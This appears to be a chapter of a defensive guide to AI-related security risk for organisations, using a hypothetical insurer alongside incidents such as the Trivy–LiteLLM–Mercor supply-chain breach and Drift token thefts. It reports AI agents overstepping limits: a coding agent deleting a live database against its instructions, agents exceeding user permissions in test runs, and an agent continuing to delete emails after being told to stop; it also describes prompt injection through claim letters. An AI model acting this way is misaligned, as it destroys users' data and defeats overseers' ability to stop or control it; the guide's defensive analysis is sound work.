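The most detailed plan for level 5 is a draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 as an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of controls. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. The draft's hypothetical attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable chips, so that companies could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

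### Is this just ordinary security?

Arguably, little of this is new. Open servers, carelessly handled keys and shared passwords caused losses long before language models existed. Yang and colleagues largely agree, but think these mistakes now occur in a new amount of unmonitored software. Smith and Ingram add that breaking into an AI system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that researchers study. For example, an intruder who can edit a model's weights on a server doesn't need to craft an input that fools the model.

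The engineer is right about most of the controls. Authentication, limited access rights, separate networks, software updates, backups and logs work for a model server as they do for a payroll server. They would prevent most of the insurer's losses described here. If the insurer's staff have time for only one thing this month, they should find every AI server and console the company runs and make sure that unauthorized users can't access any of them.

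Ordinary rate limits count requests, which works for web pages because they all cost about the same to serve. A request to a model may be a short question or a 300-page file, so rate limits for models have to count tokens or money.

Suppose the assistant normally costs £300 a day. A thief steals its key on Friday at 6 p.m. and spends £2,000 an hour until somebody checks the bill on Monday at 9 a.m. The insurer loses £126,000 in 63 hours. A cap of £600 a day would keep the loss under £2,400, since the theft spans four calendar days. But the thief could use up Monday's allowance before the claims handlers arrive, and they would then be unable to use the assistant. The insurer also needs an alert for unusually high hourly spending, and someone on duty at the weekend who can cancel the key.

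Many companies try to prevent data theft with tools that search outgoing traffic for card numbers or customers' names, but model weights contain nothing that these tools could match. Weights are very large, however, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in an enclosed network whose hardware limits how much data can leave per second, which slows a theft even if nobody notices it.

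A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for several hundred researchers to use the model at once.

This control is no use to a company that serves millions of customers from the same network, because replies to those customers need far more capacity than the limit allows. It also makes it hard to train one model across several sites. The draft requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out such training.

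The control doesn't suit small models either. If the insurer tunes a 500-megabyte fraud model, a thief could copy it through the same slow connection in just over an hour. The file is worth protecting because it may contain memorised parts of old claims, and a fraud ring could use it to practise evading detection. The insurer can protect it better with ordinary measures: encrypting the file, letting only the serving program read it, and recording every time someone copies it.

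## Vendors: AI products and components from other companies

Encrypting the fraud model protects the copy on the insurer's own server, but other companies run or supply most of the insurer's AI. The vendor surface is anything that another party can change without the organisation's consent, or that thieves can steal from that party. For example, the model supplier can replace the model overnight, and an intruder at the supplier can steal the claim letters stored there.

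Whether the insurer approves changes to a component matters more here than whether it pays for the component. An open-source library is free, but if the insurer's build system fetches the newest version every night, the library's maintainers can change the insurer's software without its approval. A developer can prevent this by keeping one version and updating it by hand.

The insurer depends on other parties in five ways:

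| Form | Example at the insurer | What the other party can change | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reached over the internet | The model behind the claims assistant | Its behaviour, price and availability | Stored prompts and replies |
| An AI feature in existing software | Meeting software that starts to summarise calls with customers | What the software reads and where it sends it | Recordings and summaries |
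| A connected assistant | A chat assistant on the website that looks up customers' records | What it does with its access | The tokens that give it access |
| An open-source component | The AI gateway | The code in the next version | Its publishing credentials, which let a thief issue a false version |
| A contractor that handles training data | A firm that labels old claims as honest or fraudulent | The labels | The claims |

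AI features added to existing software are the easiest to miss. The insurer's purchasing staff reviewed the meeting software years ago, before it had an AI summariser. When the vendor adds one and switches it on, nobody at the insurer signs anything, so nothing prompts a second review.

When an insurer's employee connects an AI assistant to customer records, she clicks "allow" once, and the vendor may then hold an access token for those records for months.

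Some losses from vendor components involve no attacker. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, broke prompt caching for customers who ran Anthropic's coding tool through Amazon's cloud. Caching makes repeated text cheaper to process. LiteLLM reports that daily spending rose two- to threefold at the customers who complained, while the answers stayed correct. Testing the answers would therefore have missed the problem, but an alert on spending would have caught it.

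### From a security scanner to a training-data company

One case from spring 2026 involved a chain of three suppliers. LiteLLM's developers checked their code with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that looks for known software flaws. LiteLLM was in turn used by Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

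The attack began in late February, when somebody exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and stole an access token. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to replace its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. For Aqua, the misconfiguration and the incomplete replacement were infrastructure failures.

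On 19 March, at 17:43 UTC, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change what Trivy's users received. Many of them run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub, the site where they keep their code, and choose a version of the add-on by its tag, a label that the owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so builds set to use an old, trusted version got the malicious one instead. The code copied secrets from the build machine's memory and files, and then the real scan ran and produced its normal report. This was a failure on the vendor surface for everyone who used the add-on.

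LiteLLM's developers were among those users. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, their build fetched Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious code found the token that lets LiteLLM's developers publish on PyPI, the public store from which Python programmers install packages. The attack came through a vendor, but losing the token was also an infrastructure problem, because a code scanner doesn't need a publishing token.

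TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. The first ran its hidden code only when the LiteLLM gateway started. The second added a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, whether or not it used LiteLLM. Both versions collected users' cloud keys, database passwords and keys for AI models, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

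Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk reports that PyPI quarantined them at about 13:38, almost three hours after the first was uploaded. LiteLLM advises treating any installation before 16:00 that day as suspect, which is the safer cutoff.

The discovery was partly luck. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was testing a plug-in for the coding tool Cursor, which installed LiteLLM without his choosing it. A bug in the malware made it start more and more copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the malware might have run unnoticed for days or weeks without this bug. Coding tools usually run on developers' own computers, so the attack had reached endpoints as well.

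The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems, and the intruder downloaded personal data. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the access to 24 to 30 March, but describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better. Mercor's losses were on its infrastructure and data surfaces. For the AI laboratories that had hired Mercor, the breach was a vendor risk three suppliers removed from the original mistake. Probably few of their staff knew that Mercor's security depended on Trivy.

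### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

Mercor (2026) reported on 25 June that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was very limited, and it found no effect on employees' data and no evidence that anyone had used the experts' data for fraud.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed much more. It said it had up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* repeats reports that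 the stolen data included the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. It also reproduces a statement in which Lapsus$ claims to have sold everything to Chinese companies, but nobody has confirmed the sale.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Forty thousand people would be under 1% of five million, so Mercor could call them a very limited subset. The claims about source code and customers' projects are harder to reconcile with Mercor's statement, and the company has not published enough detail to settle the matter.

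The commercial damage is also unclear. Hudson Rock says that Meta paused a major contract, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions by late April. But Mercor wrote in June that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months.

### Where the large numbers come from

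Press reports put the number of affected organisations at about 2,100 or over 2,500, and many also cite 434,000 "pipelines", the automated sequences of steps that build and test programs. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives more than 2,500 organisations in its text and doesn't explain the difference from its headline. The headline figure may be an earlier count.

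Both the larger number and the 434,000 come from the security firm CloudSEK, which obtained files that the attackers had captured. Another firm, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive that appears to hold the same material. Its report, *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, counts 433,909 files in the archive and links 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. The 434,000 is therefore a count of files. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, and a busy pipeline can run many times a day.

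The mistake seems to come from CloudSEK's wording. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations and More Than 434,000* counts pipelines in its headline, but it also quotes CloudSEK citing a "434,000 pipeline" figure. In the same passage, CloudSEK warns that its numbers describe reconstructed exposure and don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised.

The count of organisations could be too low or too high. Hudson Rock could link only about 27% of the files to a company, so some victims are probably missing. Some organisations may also be listed by mistake. In one file, the programmer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the leak was at its subsidiary AdsWizz.

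Most of these organisations may never have installed a malicious LiteLLM release. According to CPO Magazine, the firm SOCRadar found that the earliest record dates from 19 March at 18:05, 22 minutes after TeamPCP moved Trivy's tags and almost five days before the LiteLLM releases existed. SOCRadar also found that the Trivy compromise had already hit 95% of the organisations. A company that checked its systems only for LiteLLM at the time could have missed a leak through Trivy.

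### Tokens in a vendor's hands

The thefts through Salesloft Drift seven months earlier had a shorter attack path. Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that let it use customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for keeping client records. Google's security researchers reported that from 8 to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those accounts. The researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

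The thieves then searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, some of which people had typed into support requests. They did not need to trick the chat assistant or guess anyone's password. A second login step on employees' accounts did not stop them, because a program receives its token after somebody has logged in.

LiteLLM had a second compromise in October 2026 that also depended on a token. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace it to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the key from view and listed it for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

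On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the experimental system and found a GitHub token there. The system only needed to propose changes to code, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and had all the owner's rights. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish more often, so any two engineers could release a version. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

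### Questionnaires and contracts

Customers use vendor questionnaires to ask suppliers to describe their security, usually before signing a contract. One example is the AI-CAIQ, which accompanies the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025).

LiteLLM would probably have done well on such a questionnaire in September 2026. After March it had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, and it could truthfully have said that releases needed approval from a device in the office. But the leaked key was on an experimental system that few customers would have thought to ask about, and the device rule changed weeks later. Aqua could also have answered yes if a customer had asked in early March whether it replaced credentials after a theft. In these cases, customers would have learned little about the actual risks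 from the completed form. Many open-source projects also have nobody with time to answer 320 questions for a non-paying user.

Questions to a vendor are more useful when the customer can check the answers. A company considering Drift could have asked which records the assistant's token could read, then compared the reply with the settings in its own Salesforce account. If the token could read support requests and the assistant only needed names and email addresses, the company could have removed the token's access to those requests that day.

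No contract term would have stopped TeamPCP, and open-source licences normally include no promises about security. But contracts can limit how much customer data a vendor holds and could lose. Mercor attributes the limited effect on customers partly to the fact that, for many of them, experts work on the customer's own platform instead of Mercor's. If that is right, keeping the data on their own systems protected those customers better than any promise about how Mercor would store it. The insurer could do the same by having its labelling firm's staff work in an insurer's system that doesn't allow downloads.

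A contract can also require early warning. Mercor emailed its experts in early April about an incident but didn't notify each person of what they had lost until late June. That delay may be reasonable, since reviewing stolen data takes time. A business customer needs to hear much sooner, even without details, because it can cancel the vendor's tokens on suspicion alone. The insurer should ask for notice within a day or two of a suspected breach and name the person who will act on it.

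Terms on data use are worth having because the insurer has few other ways to control how its data is used. It can't inspect the model supplier's training runs, so if it sends the supplier claim letters, it has to rely on a promise not to train on them. Terms on new features are easier to enforce. The contract for the meeting software could require that AI features stay off until an administrator at the insurer turns them on. This only helps if someone checks the settings after each update, which the administrator can do.

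### Pinned versions

Pinning a component means specifying exactly which version to install. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs, avoided the malicious code in March because the image pinned its dependencies. People who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could get the malicious code, as could people whose other software installed LiteLLM that way.

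A version name isn't a reliable pin if the supplier, or a thief with the supplier's credentials, can point it at different code. TeamPCP used this method to reach people who had carefully chosen an old version of the Trivy add-on. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how, in October, the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images for a time. The reliable method is to pin the component's cryptographic hash, so the installation stops if the code has changed.

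The insurer still has to choose a clean version, and a signature would not have helped in October. The attacker had taken over the process that signs LiteLLM's releases, so the malicious release had a genuine signature. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it.

Waiting to install new releases would have helped in both months. The malicious LiteLLM releases were public for about three hours at most, so a rule against using any release less than three days old would have blocked them all. The rule relies on someone else installing or examining new versions early, as McMahon did by accident, but security firms now scan new packages on PyPI without a business having to run them.

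Waiting to update leaves a company exposed to flaws in the old version. A company that stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version before the March attack, avoided the malware. But that version, like the others from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, had a flaw in the code that checks the gateway's keys, which might have let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. LiteLLM has since begun sending fixes for its worst flaws to some customers privately, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The insurer could wait three days before installing ordinary updates and have a developer review urgent security fixes on the day they appear.

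The insurer can also avoid some of this work by using fewer components. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM, which connects its users to Mistral's models, was unaffected because its developers had written their own connection instead of installing the package.

### The supplier's list of parts

After 24 March, many companies first had to find out whether they had LiteLLM, because several popular frameworks for building agents install it automatically. The security firm Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments it analysed, according to Trend Micro, though its presence alone did not make a company vulnerable. If each supplier had provided an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets, libraries and services in its product, the insurer could have searched for the affected versions in minutes.

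Such a list prevents nothing, and it can leave out the part that matters. Trivy helped to build LiteLLM but was not part of the finished package, so an ordinary list of the package's contents would not have shown it. The insurer should therefore ask suppliers to list their build tools too. A list is also of little use if it is out of date. Suppliers should issue a new one with each release, in a format that a program can search. (Combining these lists with the insurer's own inventory is a separate job.)

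### Narrow, short-lived tokens

Limits on tokens would have helped at more points in these cases than any other control. If LiteLLM's publishing token had been available only to the last step of a release, the infected scanner would probably not have found it. If the experimental agent system had held a token that could only propose changes to one project, the October attacker would have had to get past a human reviewer. Drift's customers could have narrowed what the assistant's tokens could read, or accepted them only from the vendor's known internet addresses. Okta, which sells login systems, said an address restriction stopped an attempt to use its Drift token.

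Short-lived tokens, such as those that expire within an hour, stop working even if nobody remembers to cancel them. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of* reports that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys stolen in the spring and found them still valid nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

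A token that expires after an hour still gives an attacker enough time if they act at once. Hudson Rock thinks the thieves intercepted temporary cloud tokens at S&P Global, along with long-lived ones. The March malware also installed a back door on machines outside build systems, through which an intruder could have collected new tokens as the old ones expired. Short-lived tokens therefore still need narrow permissions.

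### Leaving a vendor

An exit plan describes how an organisation would stop using a vendor at short notice. It covers who cancels the vendor's tokens, how the organisation gets its data back or has it deleted, and how work continues in the meantime. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025, which cut the assistant off from every customer's records at the same time. Companies that had routed all their enquiries through Drift had to improvise a replacement unless they had a plain contact form ready.

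The most useful page of the exit plan is probably a list of every secret that the vendor's product can read. Everyone who installed a malicious LiteLLM version had to replace all the credentials on the affected machines, and a team that already has a list can do this in hours. The plan can't recover data that thieves have copied. Ending the contract also doesn't delete the vendor's copies, so the insurer should ask for written confirmation of deletion. It should cancel the tokens itself.

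### Many customers, few model providers

Most organisations that rent a leading language model rent it from one of a few companies, although exit plans usually assume that an alternative supplier is available. The insurer's claims assistant, meeting software and website chat assistant come from three vendors, but all three may send their requests to the same model provider. If that provider has an outage, the insurer loses all three at once, and competitors that rely on the same provider are also affected.

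Relying on a few large providers has advantages. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, for example, protected every customer at once. Running a model in-house can easily be worse, as the thousands of open Ollama servers suggest. A large provider probably fails less often than a small company's own server would, but each failure affects far more people.

Adding a second provider works well against outages. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. But their failures may well be related. If both rent machines in the same data centre and it fails for ten hours, the insurer loses both providers for those ten hours. An AI gateway makes it easier to switch between providers, but if the gateway fails, the insurer loses access to both.

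Using a second provider makes outages less likely to stop the assistant, but it increases the risk to confidentiality because a theft from either provider exposes claim letters. If each has a 2% chance of such a theft in a given year, using both raises the insurer's risk from 2% to nearly 4%. A good compromise is to keep the second provider on standby, with a signed contract and prompts that the developers have tested on its model, and to send it no letters until the main provider fails.

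Changing models gives only limited protection against prompt injection, because some attacks, like those in Anthropic's Gray Swan test, work on several models. A malicious letter that works against one insurer's assistant may therefore work against a competitor's, even if the two insurers use different providers.

The harder problem is that all of a provider's customers may need to switch at once. If the largest provider fails the day after a storm, thousands of companies will send their requests to the remaining two or three, which may not have enough machines to handle them. The insurer can pay in advance for reserved capacity, but no single customer knows how many others are relying on the same machines. A financial regulator could find out by asking all the insurers it supervises which provider they use and which they would switch to.

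The rule for doubtful cases assigns the risk of a single provider's outage to the manager of the supplier contract, who can arrange the standby. If all the providers fail together, she can do nothing, and the head of claims owns the risk. The department can still pay roof claims if enough of its handlers know how to read a letter, look up the policy and work out the payment themselves. They may be slow at this after two years of accepting the assistant's proposals, so the insurer should have them process some claims by hand every month.

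## Business processes: where AI output becomes a decision or a payment

The business process surface consists of the steps, approvals and limits through which AI output takes effect. At the insurer, these include who may approve a payment and up to what amount, how many proposals a handler receives in an hour, and what happens when a customer asks for payment into a new bank account. Handlers who process some claims by hand are more likely to spot a bad proposal, provided the claims department gives them time to look.

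A business process can lose money even when every technical component works as designed. Suppose a storm damages a customer's garage, which her policy does not cover, and her letter mentions only "the roof". The assistant assumes she means the house, which is covered, and proposes paying £2,000. The model is performing within its usual error rate, the application displays the proposal correctly, and the handler who approves it has the authority to do so. The head of claims could have prevented the payment, for instance by requiring handlers to confirm which building the storm hit.

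### How often reviewers catch errors

Many companies have a person check AI output for errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the system found something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something.

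AI checkers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The insurer should probably worry more about a proposal that leaves out an exclusion than about one that quotes the wrong exclusion.

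Checking only the end result is an unreliable way to supervise an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants gave tasks to an agent that operates a web browser. The result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders (the wrong order also included garlic puffs and fries), five of ten attempts at a second task and ten of twelve at a third. Many participants skipped the record of the agent's steps, or checked further only if something in the result looked unlikely. A reviewer who works this way would miss a wrong payment that looked plausible.

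People miss many errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training helped only modestly. So people may miss so many errors in AI output less because they trust machines than because careful checking is hard.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a person working with a team of AI agents detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. These figures make the person's review look worse than it was, because the agents caught many of their own errors, which lowered the person's share. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense.

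Catch rates also depend on reviewers' tools and time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check the documents in debt cases and cites its sources. People using it worked faster and made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The insurer could similarly show the handler the relevant policy clause next to the proposed amount.

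*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked drafts of company results against the published accounts. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines, and all of them with all nine lines. The experiment did not test people, but a handler who gets through forty proposals in a morning also has little time to look things up.

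None of these experiments involved insurance claims, and the share of errors was often much higher than a working assistant would produce. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings analysed concerned a planted error. If the insurer's assistant were wrong on 1% of 10,000 proposals and the handlers performed as those experts did, they would catch 44 of the 100 errors and wrongly object to 990 correct proposals. Only about 4% of their objections would be justified, and most people would soon learn to object less.

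The insurer can plant known errors among real proposals to measure what share its handlers catch, and block payment on any they miss. It should repeat this test every few months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need, although it is a position paper and not an experiment.

### What the missed errors cost

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, and handlers catch 60% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 40 get through. If each costs £2,000, the insurer loses £80,000 a month. With the 44% catch rate from *EduPanel*, it would lose £112,000.

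The loss doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the model's error rate. If that rate fell to 0.5%, the model would make 50 errors a month. But if handlers then saw errors so rarely that they caught only 20% of them, 40 would still get through.

These sums assume that errors occur by chance, but an attacker can target the claims that get the least review. Suppose half the claims are for more than £3,000, and handlers catch 90% of the errors in those but only 30% in the smaller ones. The average is still 60%, and 100 errors split evenly between the halves still cost £80,000. But an attacker who can mislead the assistant with a hidden instruction or a well-worded lie files only small claims. Out of every 100 false claims for £2,000 each, 70 get through and the insurer loses £140,000, and the attacker can file more than 100.

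The handlers would reject 30 of those claims, but if each handler saw only one or two, each one might take them for ordinary mistakes. Somebody therefore has to compare the rejected proposals. The insurer should also pick some small claims at random for a full review. If it picks 5%, an attacker who files 100 false claims has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of having at least one reviewed in full.

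*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) also supports checking cases that look fine. It simulates payment reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, with an AI system that flags suspicious cases for human reviewers. When the system flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also did ordinary reviews.

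### Authority that nobody approved as a whole

The claims assistant began with permission to search files and propose payments. Suppose that in March, after two months without problems, the head of claims lets it pay claims under £200 without approval. In June, customer service lets it update addresses and bank details because customers have complained about delays. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but a letter can now lead the assistant to change a customer's bank details and then send a payment to the new account, and nobody approved that combination.

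Organisations can delegate tasks to AI agents one by one without revisiting who oversees the agents or who answers for the consequences. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a January 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, calls this "autonomy creep". Several agents may also reuse access granted for a single task, which makes the problem worse. The briefing draws on 62 interviews with executives at 41 organisations, so it is good evidence that executives recognise the problem, but not of how common it is. The consultancy BCG similarly warns that giving a successful agent more autonomy may not trigger a full review.

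The obvious remedy is to make someone responsible for reviewing an agent's total authority whenever somebody adds to it. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* describes One NZ, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents in early 2026 and deploys none without a named business owner. The chief financial officer, for example, owned an agent that reconciles accounts.

Companies have long kept registers of which employees may sign for what. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) asks how many AI agents would appear on such a register today. An entry for the claims assistant would have listed its payment limit alongside its access to bank details, and someone might have noticed that the combination was a problem.

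### A deletion that the permissions allowed

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud company Railway. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

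An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live data and backups, which were stored on the same volume, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and disruption for the company's customers. Railway later recovered the data, according to the website Botcrawl.

The agent broke an instruction, and no technical limit stopped it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the agent's access token worked in both the test and the live environment, and that Railway's system deleted a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. The broad token was an infrastructure weakness, and the missing confirmation was a vendor weakness. The business process weakness was that nobody at PocketOS had to approve the deletion of live data.

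SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents went beyond what their users had allowed in 19.2% of test runs. A company that relies on written instructions to prevent irreversible actions should expect agents to take some of those actions anyway.

### The finance chief on the video call

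Staff can also act on AI output without knowing that AI produced it. In January 2024, an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with an AI-generated version of the company's chief financial officer. As Yee-Sobraques (2026) notes in *The Infinite Surface*, the fraudsters did not break into a network or steal a password.

The finance department was in a better position to prevent the loss than whoever runs the video software, because it could have required more proof of identity than a face on a video call before anyone transferred $25 million. Yee-Sobraques locates the attack in the "communication layer", but the software carried the call as it should.

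### Approvals, limits and call-backs

Separation of duties means splitting a risky task so that no single person or program can complete it. At the insurer, a program that proposes payments shouldn't approve them, and one that changes bank details shouldn't be able to send money to the new account.

The second check helps only if it is independent of the first. If both handlers read the assistant's summary instead of the customer's letter, they will share its mistakes. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, malicious code changed what the authorised signers saw on their screens, according to Yee-Sobraques. Adding another signer who saw the same false display would have made little difference.

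A second AI system is also only partly independent of the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes, because the judges made many of the same errors. Still, Litvak's systems together caught 22 more errors than the best single system, so adding a different system is useful if it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Litvak did not measure how many false alarms the systems raised.

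A payment limit works even if nobody recognises the error, but a limit on single payments is easy to get around. If the assistant may pay up to £200 by itself, an attacker can file fifty claims for £190 and collect £9,500. The insurer also needs a daily limit. If that were £2,000, the fifty claims would take at least five days to pay, and staff would have time to notice them. Both limits should be in the payment system, where text in a letter can't change them.

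In a call-back, an employee who receives an unusual request ends the call and phones the supposed requester on a number the company already had. This would probably have stopped the Hong Kong transfer, since fraudsters who can imitate a finance chief on a call they started usually can't answer the real finance chief's phone. The number must not come from the request itself, and it shouldn't come from a record that the claims assistant can edit, because an attacker could change the number first and then wait for the call.

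### Time to undo a mistake

Some controls keep an action reversible for a while. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions requested by programs, according to Botcrawl. The insurer could hold the first payment to any new bank account for 24 hours. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, so it makes little sense to hold every payment.

MIT CISR suggests deciding how much freedom to give an AI system by asking how ambiguous the decision is and how much harm a mistake could do, including how hard it would be to reverse. A £150 claim for a broken window is clear-cut and a mistake would cost little, so the insurer could automate it and watch for unusual patterns. A person should decide a £60,000 claim that depends on whether a storm or years of wear damaged the roof. One NZ concluded that having a human answer every customer question would slow its service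 without necessarily improving the results. The experiments on reviewers suggest that this conclusion is often right, and that handlers' time is better spent on fewer claims.

An organisation also needs a way to stop an agent in the middle of a task. SmarterArticles describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent in February 2026 to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer.

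An agent may not stop when it receives a message telling it to, because the message is only more text input to the model. Cancelling the agent's credentials or shutting down the program that runs it is dependable. The insurer should test this in advance and make sure that someone on duty can do it. Staff also need a record of what the agent has finished. If someone stops the assistant after 300 of 700 payments, staff have to know which customers already have their money.

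An organisation may not have time to stop an agent. Yee-Sobraques wants companies to treat the average time to contain an incident as their main measure, which makes sense for a fraud that lasts for weeks. But the PocketOS incident took nine seconds, too little time for anyone there to react. Fast and irreversible actions need approval before the agent takes them.

### Treating a model as an insider

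In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) proposed in October that companies treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders. He argues that a company should assume from the start that a model is compromised, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, even if it isn't malicious.

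Most of Nadella's proposals resemble how companies already manage staff. A company should give each model limited access and keep a record of its actions that nobody can alter. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut one down mid-task. He also wants the controls to be outside the model, so that they still work if it misbehaves. This is good advice for the insurer, and it would have helped PocketOS, where only an instruction to the agent protected the live database.

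Separation of duties is a weaker control on two copies of a model than on two employees. It works on people partly because two clerks who want to steal must trust each other with the secret, and both risk prison. The same letter can mislead both copies of a model without any agreement between them, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter them. The insurer should therefore count approvals from two copies of the same model as one signature.

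A misled assistant could approve thousands of false claims overnight, whereas a dishonest clerk might approve a few dozen before a colleague becomes suspicious. A manager can also question the clerk and judge whether the story makes sense. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, but such an answer is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. Nadella says that companies must be able to reconstruct events without relying on the model's own account.

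A more basic limit is that insider controls mainly restrict what an insider can reach and do. They don't help much when the assistant, acting within its permissions, proposes paying £2,000 for a garage roof that the policy doesn't cover and a tired handler approves it. They also do nothing to stop a fraudster on a video call, because the fraudster isn't an insider.

### A firm that uses no AI

A firm can be exposed to AI misuse even if it has never bought an AI product. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate the voice of the finance director at a twelve-person building firm. They call the bookkeeper and ask her to send £40,000 to a new supplier before five o'clock. An inventory of the firm's AI systems would not include this risk, because the firm has no AI systems. It still has a business process surface under the definition used here, because criminals are misusing AI against it at a point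 where it can apply a control.

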